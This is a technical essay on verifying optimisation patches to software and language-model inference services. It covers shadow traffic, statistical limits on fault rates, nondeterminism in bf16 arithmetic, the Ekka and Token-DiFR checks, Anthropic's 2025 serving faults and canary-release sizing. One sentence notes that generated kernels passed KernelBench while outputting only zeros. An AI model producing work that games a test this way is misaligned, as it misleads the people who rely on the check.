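Shadow testing can disrupt production, although Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* lists "zero impact to production environment" among the technique's advantages. Nadgowda and colleagues describe a change to Meta's ranking code that collapsed a batch of items into a single row before sending it to a prediction service shared with production. The malformed input left some of that service's workers unable to answer any requests until they restarted. An AI-written patch that rearranges arrays could easily introduce the same error.

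Meta now replays requests on isolated copies of some services and on only a few workers in others, and it stops an experiment if errors persist. Over 90 days, workers in the isolated ranking services crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times, though many were repeats of the same crash.

Load and timing are also hard to copy. Another fault at Meta crashed a worker if a request timed out while a background task was still using its data. Ordinary traffic rarely triggered the fault, but replay changed the queues and response times enough to trigger it repeatedly. Replay can therefore expose timing faults, but it can also miss faults that occur only under exact production conditions.

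Language-model services process several users' requests together in a batch, so a copied request will usually run in a different batch from the original. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fast approximate method for picking the most probable next tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A copied request could easily have failed to trigger the fault because it ran in a batch of a different size.

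In a conversation, users see only the baseline's replies, so their next copied message may respond to something the patched version would never have written. Shadow traffic can still check each turn separately if both versions receive the same history. Detecting the Claude Code fault, which kept clearing the model's reasoning after an hour's pause, would have required copying whole sessions, including the pause. Copied traffic cannot show how users would react to a slower or worse answer. Netflix relies on canary releases to check whether people still press play as often.

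Cost limits how much traffic an operator can copy. Scientist's author told InfoQ (2016) that running both versions costs about twice as much as running one if the new code is no faster. If a patch reduces a service's computing cost by 1%, copying all the traffic for one day would use up about 100 days of savings, while copying 1% of it would use up about one day's. An operator with thousands of small patches would probably do best to test them in groups and split a group only when a mismatch appears.

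Privacy also limits what copied traffic can reveal. Netflix doesn't replay requests for personal information, which protects users but leaves that part of the service untested. Software can compare answers without anyone reading them, but investigating a mismatch usually requires seeing the request. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that faults were harder to investigate because its privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations with Claude. An AI optimiser may also need access to the user's data to repair a mismatch.

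### What a clean run proves

Suppose a fault affects a share p of requests, and the operator copies n requests at random. The probability that a single copy is unaffected is 1 − p, so the probability that all n are unaffected is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A fault that affects one in 10 million requests has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million copied requests. The operator would need to copy about 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

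The formula also gives an upper limit on p after a run with no mismatches. The limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%, or (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is

p ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence.

A patch that handles ten million copied requests without a fault could still fail on 3 requests in every 10 million. In a service with a billion requests a day, that would be about 300 wrong answers a day.

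If a day of copied traffic shows no wrong answers, the number the patch could still produce per day in full service depends only on the share of traffic copied. At 1%, it could be up to 300, whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. At 100%, as in GitHub's merge experiment, the limit is about three. At Meta's lowest recording rate, one request in 100,000, it is 300,000. A sample that small can be enough to measure a slowdown, but it is very weak evidence that wrong answers are rare.

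Only distinct requests to the final version count towards n. GitHub's clean 24 hours count, but the four days of fixes before them don't, because each fix produced a new version. Replaying the same thousand requests a million times may expose timing faults, but for a fault that depends on a request's contents, n is still a thousand.

The calculation also assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample. A test that finds no errors on a Tuesday is poor evidence about month-end billing. Chen and Nalla say that the settings Unicron uses to aggregate data change daily, so even a perfect match on its held-back messages may soon be out of date. A longer test helps with regular cycles. In *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring*, Wakim describes how Datadog ran two complete versions of a routing service and compared their responses every 30 seconds for weeks before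 switching.

### Choosing which requests to copy

A random sample contains few requests from the rare parts of a service. Suppose a service runs on three kinds of chip, and the operator can copy at most a million requests. The table shows the chance of finding a fault that affects one in 20,000 requests on a single kind of chip.

| Chip | Share of traffic | Copies in a random sample | Chance of finding the fault | Copies if divided equally | Chance of finding the fault |
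|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 900,000 | over 99.9% | 333,000 | over 99.9% |
| B | 9% | 90,000 | 99% | 333,000 | over 99.9% |
| C | 1% | 10,000 | 39% | 333,000 | over 99.9% |

Dividing the copies equally weakens the check on chip A, where the highest fault rate compatible with a clean run rises from about 3 to 9 per million. An equal split is still usually better when a patch contains separate code for each kind of chip, because results on A then provide little evidence about C.

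The operator can group requests by type of input in the same way. Batch size is harder to control because the server forms batches as requests arrive, but the operator can replay recorded requests in batches of any size. Three kinds of chip, eight ranges of batch size and five types of input make 120 combinations. If 30,000 copied requests for each combination, or 3.6 million in total, showed no faults, the operator could put an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the fault rate within any given combination.

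Grouping works only if the groups match the cause of the fault. An engineer who knows that a kernel handles large batches differently can make sure the sample includes them. No obvious grouping would have picked out files with exactly 768 conflicts, and GitHub found that fault only because it compared so many merges.

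## How can anyone tell whether the patched system still gives the same outputs?

An operator can compare a patched version's answers with the baseline's, but only after deciding which differences count as faults. In a service that looks up customer records, any changed character is a fault. A language model can give different replies to the same request even when its code hasn't changed, so a changed word is weak evidence that the patch caused a fault.

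### Four standards of sameness

The strictest standard requires the patched version to return exactly the same bits as the baseline for the same input. This standard suits most data services, and Datadog's Unicron applies it by comparing hashes. A single mismatch is enough to reject a patch, so nobody has to judge how large a difference matters.

A kernel usually has to match the reference implementation only within a tolerance, which is a looser standard. This also suits a data service that averages fractional numbers in parallel, because the order of the additions may vary and slightly change the result. Choosing the tolerance is the hard part, as the kernels that passed KernelBench while outputting only zeros showed.

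The natural standard for text from a language model is that the patched system should give each possible output the same probability as the baseline does. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving system converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If the baseline answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time, the patched version should too, even though their individual answers will often differ. Rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, so in practice the patched version passes if it differs from the baseline no more than two correct versions differ from each other.

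The loosest standard is that the patched system gets the same score on tasks. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, relies on this standard and runs mathematics, reasoning and function-calling tests every night on 17 combinations of model and hardware (Luu, 2026, *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*). The project invested in this system after version 0.20.0 passed its ordinary tests in May 2026 but broke one model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and badly slowed another.

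Task scores measure something users care about, but they can miss small faults. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the scores of two independent runs typically differ by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. A fault that spoils one answer in a hundred would lower the score by only 0.8 points, and the test would need about 20,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical noise. An inference service can reasonably check each kernel against a numerical tolerance, compare the distributions of whole replies, and keep task scores as a backstop.

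### Why correct systems return different bits

Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the rounding rule for ties picks 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

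Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that when a server gives different outputs for the same input, the main cause is the number of requests it happens to process together. Engineers often blame the chip's parallel processors, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this explanation is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip gave identical bits every time.

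One user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If only one request needs the sum, the kernel splits it between two processors to keep both busy, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests each need a sum, each processor calculates whole sums, adding from left to right. With the numbers 256, 1, 1 and 1, the split sum gives 258 in bf16 and the left-to-right sum gives 256.

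The effect on text can be large. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and made it always choose the most probable token, which should have removed any randomness. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Neither answer is wrong, but a test that compared pairs of replies for identical text would have reported thousands of mismatches.

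Harmless rounding differences can also change task scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version changed both replies and accuracy. The effect was largest in reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long reasoning.

### What it costs to remove the noise

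A batch-invariant kernel adds its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

These kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In the lab's test of 1,000 short replies, its better version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another open-source engine, and recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging. In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one request that needed repeatable output was added to ten that did not, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

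The latest figures for the slowdown vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels raised the time for one generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds and cut throughput by up to 74%. Their alternative, which took 32.6 milliseconds, processes each prompt alone and pads every generation batch to the same size, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. *EigenAI (2026)* reports only about 1.8% more delay with custom kernels on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. A company that serves a few models on one kind of chip might get close to that figure, but the general-purpose modes still look too slow for most live traffic.

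The repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang don't always give repeatable outputs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them by varying the batch, the way the engine divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On a Llama model, three of the four configurations matched to the last bit in every comparison, but on a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. The team's own engine, which combines fixed kernels with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. Qin and colleagues also point out that an engine could return the same incorrect numbers every time.

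An operator can check patches in a repeatable mode on test machines only, so the mode's speed matters less than it would in production. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists testing and validation among the uses of its mode, which runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. After a patch to scheduling or caching, the system should return the same bits as before, provided the unpatched system already returns identical bits across repeated runs of that model. This check won't work for a rewritten kernel that adds numbers in a different order. The mode also uses different kernels from the ones that serve users, so the check could miss a fault in the faster production kernels.

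### How often inference engines give wrong answers

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs reported in five open-source engines up to December 2024. About 65% caused crashes, 13% produced unexpected output and 1% were "silent errors", a label the paper reserves for hidden defects such as a conversion tool writing a broken model file without warning. Most unexpected outputs are also silent errors in the ordinary sense, and the two categories together make up about 14% of the bugs.

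Of the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was loading or running a model, 121 (18%) gave unexpected output, and 102 of those affected the generated text. Garbled characters accounted for 37 and meaningless text for 20, both of which a reader or a simple filter might detect. These shares probably understate silent errors, because the study counts only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and resolved, and crashes are much harder to overlook.

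In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 cases of silent errors by searching the issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage". This method can't show how common silent errors are, only what they look like. Among the 70 resolved cases, 43.8% of the symptoms were lower benchmark scores with text that looked normal, 24.7% were nonsense, 23.6% were inconsistent outputs and 7.9% were other symptoms, such as malformed data.

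The engine's logic caused 30.6% of cases, the model's definition 25.5% and kernels 24.5%. The remaining 19.4% came from rounding, with no mistake in the logic, so an operator can't assume a numerical difference is harmless just because rounding caused it.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model, running on vLLM, priced a $29 food order at $100. The model's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark had dropped by nearly 30%, but vLLM reported no error. A wrong setting limited every layer to nearby text, when only five in every six should have been limited. According to the University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026) page, developers took three months to find the cause.

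### Ekka's error ratio

Ekka is a tool for finding which part of an engine causes such an error. It runs the same model in the faulty engine and in a trusted reference implementation, usually Hugging Face's Transformers library. It records each component's output and looks for the earliest component after which the error stays high. Engines divide the work differently, so an AI agent matches the components and writes code that converts their outputs to the same layout.

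For each component, Ekka divides the tested engine's error by the reference's own rounding error:

error ratio = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ ÷ (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the tested engine's output, and X_R is the reference's output in the same low-precision format. Y_R is the reference's output in a more precise format, usually 32-bit, and serves as the right answer. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

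Suppose the precise answer is the pair (3.000, 4.000) and the low-precision reference gives (3.006, 4.008), an error of 0.010. If the tested engine gives (2.994, 4.008), its error is also 0.010, so the ratio of its error to the reference's is 1.0 even though the two outputs differ. If it gives (3.030, 4.040), its error is 0.050 and the ratio is 5.

Gu and colleagues treat ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. In every setting they tested, at least 99% of healthy components had ratios of 1.41 or less. Faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. The gap is wide enough that raising the threshold to 2.5 hardly changed the results.

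The main problem with a fixed tolerance is that it can pass a wrong kernel when the correct values are small. The ratio of the kernel's error to the reference's rounding error solves this, because the allowed error shrinks with the values. If the reference's rounding error is 1% of the correct values, a kernel that returns only zeros has a ratio of 100, however small those values are.

The ratio can still be close to 1 when a single number in a large array is badly wrong. Suppose an array has a million entries, each with a rounding error of one unit. The total error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared errors, is 1,000 units. If the patch makes one entry wrong by 100 units, the total rises to about 1,005 and the ratio is only 1.005. A release gate should therefore also check the largest error in any single entry.

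Ekka was built to diagnose known faults, but the ratio would work well as a gate for rewritten kernels. Matching components should be easier than in the original setting, because a patched engine and its baseline usually have the same structure. The operator would run both on the same inputs and reject the patch if the ratio rose and stayed high.

On 17 real errors, Ekka's first attempt included the faulty component among its three candidates 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the engines' developers confirmed. The team tested only errors it could reproduce, and left out some that needed special hardware or very specific combinations of simultaneous requests and text lengths. Gu and colleagues say the method is less suitable for concurrency bugs and hardware corruption, where the error doesn't recur reliably.

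### Replaying tokens with the same random seed

Unlike Ekka, which needs access to the engine's internal numbers, Token-DiFR, presented in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), needs only the prompt, the returned text and the sampling settings. A trusted copy of the model, called the verifier, reads the prompt and the reply and calculates which token it would have picked at each position, given the tokens the service had already written. This prevents an early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison, as it would if the verifier wrote its own reply. The verifier can also process all positions at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating the text.

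The random choice of tokens is repeatable too. vLLM and most other modern engines add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. A seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, determines those numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. For token i, the total is

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the logit, g_i is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If the verifier would pick token v but the service returned token s, the score at that position is

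score = z_v − z_s.

The score is zero when they agree. The example below has a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the service returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.08 | 2.08 | 0.02 |
| B | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.60 |

The verifier would pick B. If the service returned A, a tiny rounding difference could explain it, but rounding would much less plausibly explain C. A token that the service's settings should have excluded gets the maximum score. Karvonen and colleagues average the scores over many tokens, capping them first so that a few extreme ones don't dominate.

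In tests of Token-DiFR, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct runs. The tests also covered 4-bit quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. This is a useful stand-in for a patch that gains speed through an unnoticed loss of accuracy. Token-DiFR distinguished the 4-bit model's output from correct output almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

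Differences in hardware made the test weaker for one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the team accepted correct runs on two generations of NVIDIA chip as normal, the range of harmless scores widened. The test still found 4-bit quantisation, but it could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the service, the test detected both changes within a few thousand tokens.

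Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a rare bug. For 1% of tokens, the faulty service chose uniformly at random from the 2 or 32 most probable tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions on a Llama model. On the Qwen model with mixed hardware, the average score missed the two-token version, which is unsurprising because a random choice between the top two tokens often gives the right one. Giving more weight to rare, large scores restored good results. An operator should therefore track at least two summaries of the scores, one for small, widespread changes and one for rare, large errors.

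The method requires the seed, an exact description of how the service picks tokens, and the model's weights, which an operator checking its own service has. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. An optimisation patch that changes how the service uses its random numbers would produce many mismatches even if the output distribution stayed the same.

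The team's other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers. It needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but it can't check how the service picks tokens from the logits.

### Comparing samples only

If the seed is unavailable or the patch changes how the service uses it, an operator can still compare collections of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. The operator puts the same prompts to both versions many times and measures how similar the replies are. Similarity here is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. The test then calculates

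discrepancy = average similarity within the baseline's replies + average similarity within the patched version's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose the baseline writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the patched version writes "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two baseline replies match at two word positions, and so do the two patched replies. Comparing each baseline reply with each patched reply gives 2, 1, 1 and 2 matches, an average of 1.5. The discrepancy is the sum of the two within-version counts minus twice the cross-version average, or 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If both versions had the same output distribution, the discrepancy would average zero over many repetitions.

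To test whether a discrepancy could be due to chance, the operator randomly divides all the replies into two new sets and recalculates the discrepancy. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the operator rejects the patch if the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of those from the random splits. A good patch will fail this test about one time in 20.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, though an operator would often regard that difference as harmless. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per service. Eleven services gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's released weights. *AgentProv (2026)* applies the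 same kind of test to an AI agent's choice of tools.

The test needs few resources and no access to the service's internals, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of replies, a sample of 250 will contain about two faulty replies. The test also needs several replies to each prompt, and most live requests arrive only once, so it suits checking a patch before release better than monitoring live traffic.

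### How to run a continuous monitor

Token-DiFR is the best of the three for continuous monitoring because it can use ordinary live replies. The service records each request's seed, and a separate machine replays a random sample of requests soon afterwards.

Suppose a service writes 10 million replies a day, each about 500 tokens long. Replaying one in 10,000 on the reference implementation checks 1,000 replies, or 500,000 tokens, a day. Even if the reference implementation needs ten times as much computing per reply as the service, this adds about 0.1% to the total computing. The sample is large enough to catch a fault that affects all traffic, but if it shows no mismatches that day, a fault could still affect up to 0.3% of replies, by the 3/n rule.

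To set the threshold, the operator collects scores from versions known to be correct, on every kind of chip in use. The operator then averages the scores in batches of, say, 5,000 tokens and sets the threshold so that only 1% of correct batches exceed it. Karvonen and colleagues use this false-alarm rate, and also suggest measuring the effect of a small deliberate change, such as a temperature of 1.1, to decide how much variation to accept. The operator can check that the alarm works by running a known fault through the monitor.

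At that threshold, 100 batches a day would produce about one false alarm a day. If an engineer spends two hours on each, false alarms will take up about 730 hours of work a year, and the staff will probably learn to ignore the monitor. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the false alarms to about one every 100 days, if the batches are independent. It also delays detection slightly. Batches arrive about every 14 minutes, so a fault that triggers the alarm in half of them would take about an hour and a half to produce two in a row. But batches aren't fully independent, because a new kind of chip could raise all the scores at once. The operator should therefore recalibrate whenever the hardware changes.

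A fault in 0.8% of replies would be harder to see, because most batches of ten replies would contain no bad one. Counting suspicious replies works better than averaging. If 1% of correct replies exceed the threshold for suspicion, the operator would expect about 10 suspicious replies a day without the fault, and the fault would add at most eight more. One day's increase could easily be chance, but after four days the total could reach about 72 instead of 40, which chance would almost never produce. Separate counts for each model and kind of chip would help the operator detect the fault sooner if it affected only one of them.

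Every patch should be compared against the same reference. If each accepted patch became the new reference, hundreds of small changes in the outputs could add up to a large one without triggering an alarm.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers. They are a good test of these methods because two involved performance optimisations and none caused an obvious failure. The account below comes from Anthropic's own postmortem.

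The oldest fault began on August 5, when the company's software started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how the software shared work between servers made the problem far worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

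On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some received code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit arithmetic to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, which caused the most probable token to be dropped. The engineers added a workaround.

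In late August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite of its token-picking code that fixed the precision mismatch, so the engineers removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a compiler bug in approximate top-k, a fast method for picking tokens. The bug caused errors only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after approximate top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

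Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12 after user reports consistent with the bug. It couldn't reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Before these releases, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and canary groups. It says its evaluations didn't capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered an 80% benchmark score by only 0.64 points, even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers would not have detected the routing fault.

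Anthropic doesn't explain exactly why the canary groups missed the faults. Bad answers would not have shown up in measurements of crashes or delay, which are the easiest things to compare in a canary release. The routing fault also affected few requests until August 29, more than three weeks after it began, when a change that seemed unrelated made it worse. Symptoms differed between models and hardware platforms, so user complaints didn't point to a single cause, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

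Token replay could probably have caught at least the two faults in token selection. A Thai character in an English reply would usually have received the maximum score. If the most probable token had a 90% chance and the next one 5%, dropping the first at temperature zero would have scored about 2.9, far more than rounding would normally explain. The monitor described above might also have detected the routing fault within about four days, if the wrong servers produced measurably different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for their work. They attribute the stray characters to the bug that dropped tokens, but Anthropic traces them to the wrong setting.

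The verifier would have needed its own code for picking tokens, because a verifier that used the same compiler and approximate method might have made the same mistake and reported a match. Anthropic's test code for the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. An operator could therefore calculate the logits on the same kind of chip as the service, to keep rounding differences small. It could then run the token-picking step, which is typically only a few dozen lines of code, separately on an ordinary processor.

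Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. It also replaced approximate top-k, the optimisation behind the hardest of the three bugs, with an exact method. Its engineers had found during the investigation that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, so the approximation was saving very little time.

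## How large and how long must a canary release be?

A canary release is the first stage in which real users receive the patched version's answers. It must be large enough to reveal the faults the operator cares about and small enough that those faults harm few people. A patch that breaks a fifth of requests shows up within seconds, but a small rise in a rare error can take hours or days to confirm.

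Canaries seem to prevent outages. Waze, the navigation company, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud. In *Canary Analysis Service*, Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe the system Google uses to evaluate hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. They believe it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but admit that such estimates are hard to make because nobody can observe how bad a prevented outage would have been.

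### The canary and its control group

The operator starts a few servers, the canary, on the patched version and sends them a small share of live traffic, perhaps 1%. At the same time, the operator starts a control group of equally many new servers on the baseline version and sends them the same amount of traffic. Kaul and Phillips say in *Introducing Kayenta* that three servers in each group is typical for Kayenta, a tool that Google and Netflix built to compare the two groups. Netflix's slides from QCon New York (2015) show a larger example, with six servers in the canary, six in the control group and 88 left unchanged.

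The control servers need to be new because a newly started server has empty caches and behaves differently from one that has run for days. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide for the release tool that runs Kayenta, therefore recommends starting both groups at the same time. This matters even more for an optimisation patch, because a faster program on a cold canary could look slower than the old program on warm servers. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is even worse, since traffic changes with the hour and day of the week.

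The operator must measure the canary and control groups separately. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliable services, a faulty version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The error rate for the whole service is then 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise.

Google recommends choosing a few metrics, perhaps no more than a dozen, that best reflect problems users would notice. For a web service, these are usually error codes and delay. It advises against using processor use as a metric because it is noisy and changes in it are often harmless, but a patch meant to reduce processor use has to be judged on it. Processor time per request is a better measure than the load on the whole machine, which other programs also affect.

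Kayenta runs a statistical test on each metric and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Spinnaker's guide suggests starting with three runs of an hour each, failing the patch if any run scores below 75 and passing it only if the last run scores at least 95. Kayenta can refer scores in between to a person, but a pipeline with no human reviewer should treat them as failures. A combined score can hide one bad metric among many good ones, so the guide recommends marking error rates as critical, which fails the whole canary if any of them fails.

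If the canary passes, the operator widens the release in steps. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends a few hours to a day at the canary stage, to look for severe faults such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and then stages of 10%, 50% and 100%. Starting small limits the damage while the tools collect data, which takes at least five minutes for Google's analysis service. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second and a patch breaks 20% of them. In five minutes, a full release would cause 600,000 failed requests, a 5% canary 30,000 and a 1% canary 6,000.

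### How many requests the comparison needs

Let p₁ be the control group's error rate and p₂ the higher rate that the operator wants to be able to detect. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. If the test wrongly stops 5% of harmless patches (the 5% level), z_α is 1.96. If it catches a fault of this size 80% of the time (80% power), z_β is 0.84.

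For a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, the first term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0022 and the squared difference is 0.00000004. Detecting the rise therefore requires about 431,000 requests in each group, which takes 72 minutes if each group receives 100 requests a second.

| Rise in error rate | Requests in each group | Time at 100 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% to 0.50% | 2,900 | 29 seconds |
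| 0.10% to 0.20% | 23,500 | 4 minutes |
| 0.10% to 0.12% | 431,000 | 72 minutes |
| 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 4.6 hours |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample required. A group that receives one request a second would need five days to detect the rise to 0.12%, so canaries on a small service will miss faults of that size.

A similar formula applies to speed. If the standard deviation of processor time per request equals its average, confirming a saving of 0.5% takes about 630,000 requests in each group. Even then, small differences between the two groups' machines could obscure the saving, which helps explain why Google's ECO team measures its patches across the whole fleet.

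These figures assume that requests succeed or fail independently, but they often don't. If one of three canary servers is on an overloaded part of the network, a third of the group's requests are affected together. Adding servers then helps more than waiting longer.

### Why looking early causes false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the operator runs the test once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Engineers want to stop a bad release quickly, so they check sooner. Each check can produce a false alarm by chance, and ten evenly spaced checks raise the overall rate from 5% to about 19%.

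Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that engineers at Netflix repeatedly tested canary results as data arrived. To measure how this affected false alarms, the researchers simulated 100 canaries in which the two groups were identical, and ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 canaries. A sequential test, designed for continuous checking, raised none.

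Their test compares whole distributions, such as those of the delay between pressing play and seeing the video. For every possible delay, it calculates the share of users who waited no longer than that, giving one curve for the canary and one for the control group. It then draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. If the two bands separate anywhere, the groups differ.

For a single look at n observations, with a probability α of being wrong, the band extends above and below the curve by

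√(ln(2/α) ÷ 2n)

The sequential test uses a wider band, which has to contain the true curve at every sample size at once:

0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) ÷ n)

With 10,000 observations and α at 5%, the first band extends 1.4 percentage points either way and the second 2.8. Because the second band is twice as wide, it needs about four times as much data for the same precision, but it lets the operator check the results after every request and stop as soon as the bands for the two versions no longer overlap.

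This trade-off is well worth making for large faults. In one Netflix canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues say the older method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

Comparing whole distributions also suits optimisation patches. A kernel tuned to common input sizes can be faster on average but much slower on rare large inputs, as one of Meta's was. It would pass a test that compares only averages, but comparing the whole distribution could detect the extra slow requests.

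Small changes in the rate of rare errors take many requests to detect. Lindon and colleagues compare error rates by applying their test to the time gaps between errors. By their formula, detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% would take roughly 7 million requests in each group, about 16 times as many as a single test at the end would need. An operator can use both methods by allowing, say, a 1% false-alarm rate for a sequential test that runs throughout and 4% for one ordinary test at a fixed finishing time, which keeps the total at or below 5%.

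### When patches arrive faster than canaries finish

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time on a service, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results. At 72 minutes each, that allows 20 a day, and an AI optimiser could easily propose more patches than that. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, recommend canaries as a defence for companies whose AI models write a growing share of the code. At their company, CloudKitchens, over 80% of service releases go through a canary. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection. Their experience therefore doesn't show how well canaries work without that inspection.

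False alarms also add up across metrics. If a canary tests 20 independent metrics at the 1% level, the chance that a harmless patch passes them all is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of harmless patches are stopped by mistake. Testing each metric at the 0.05% level lowers the overall false alarm rate to about 1%, but detecting the rise from 0.10% to 0.12% then takes about 1.03 million requests in each group instead of 640,000. Testing fewer metrics takes fewer requests, and Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good metrics worked much better than many weak ones.

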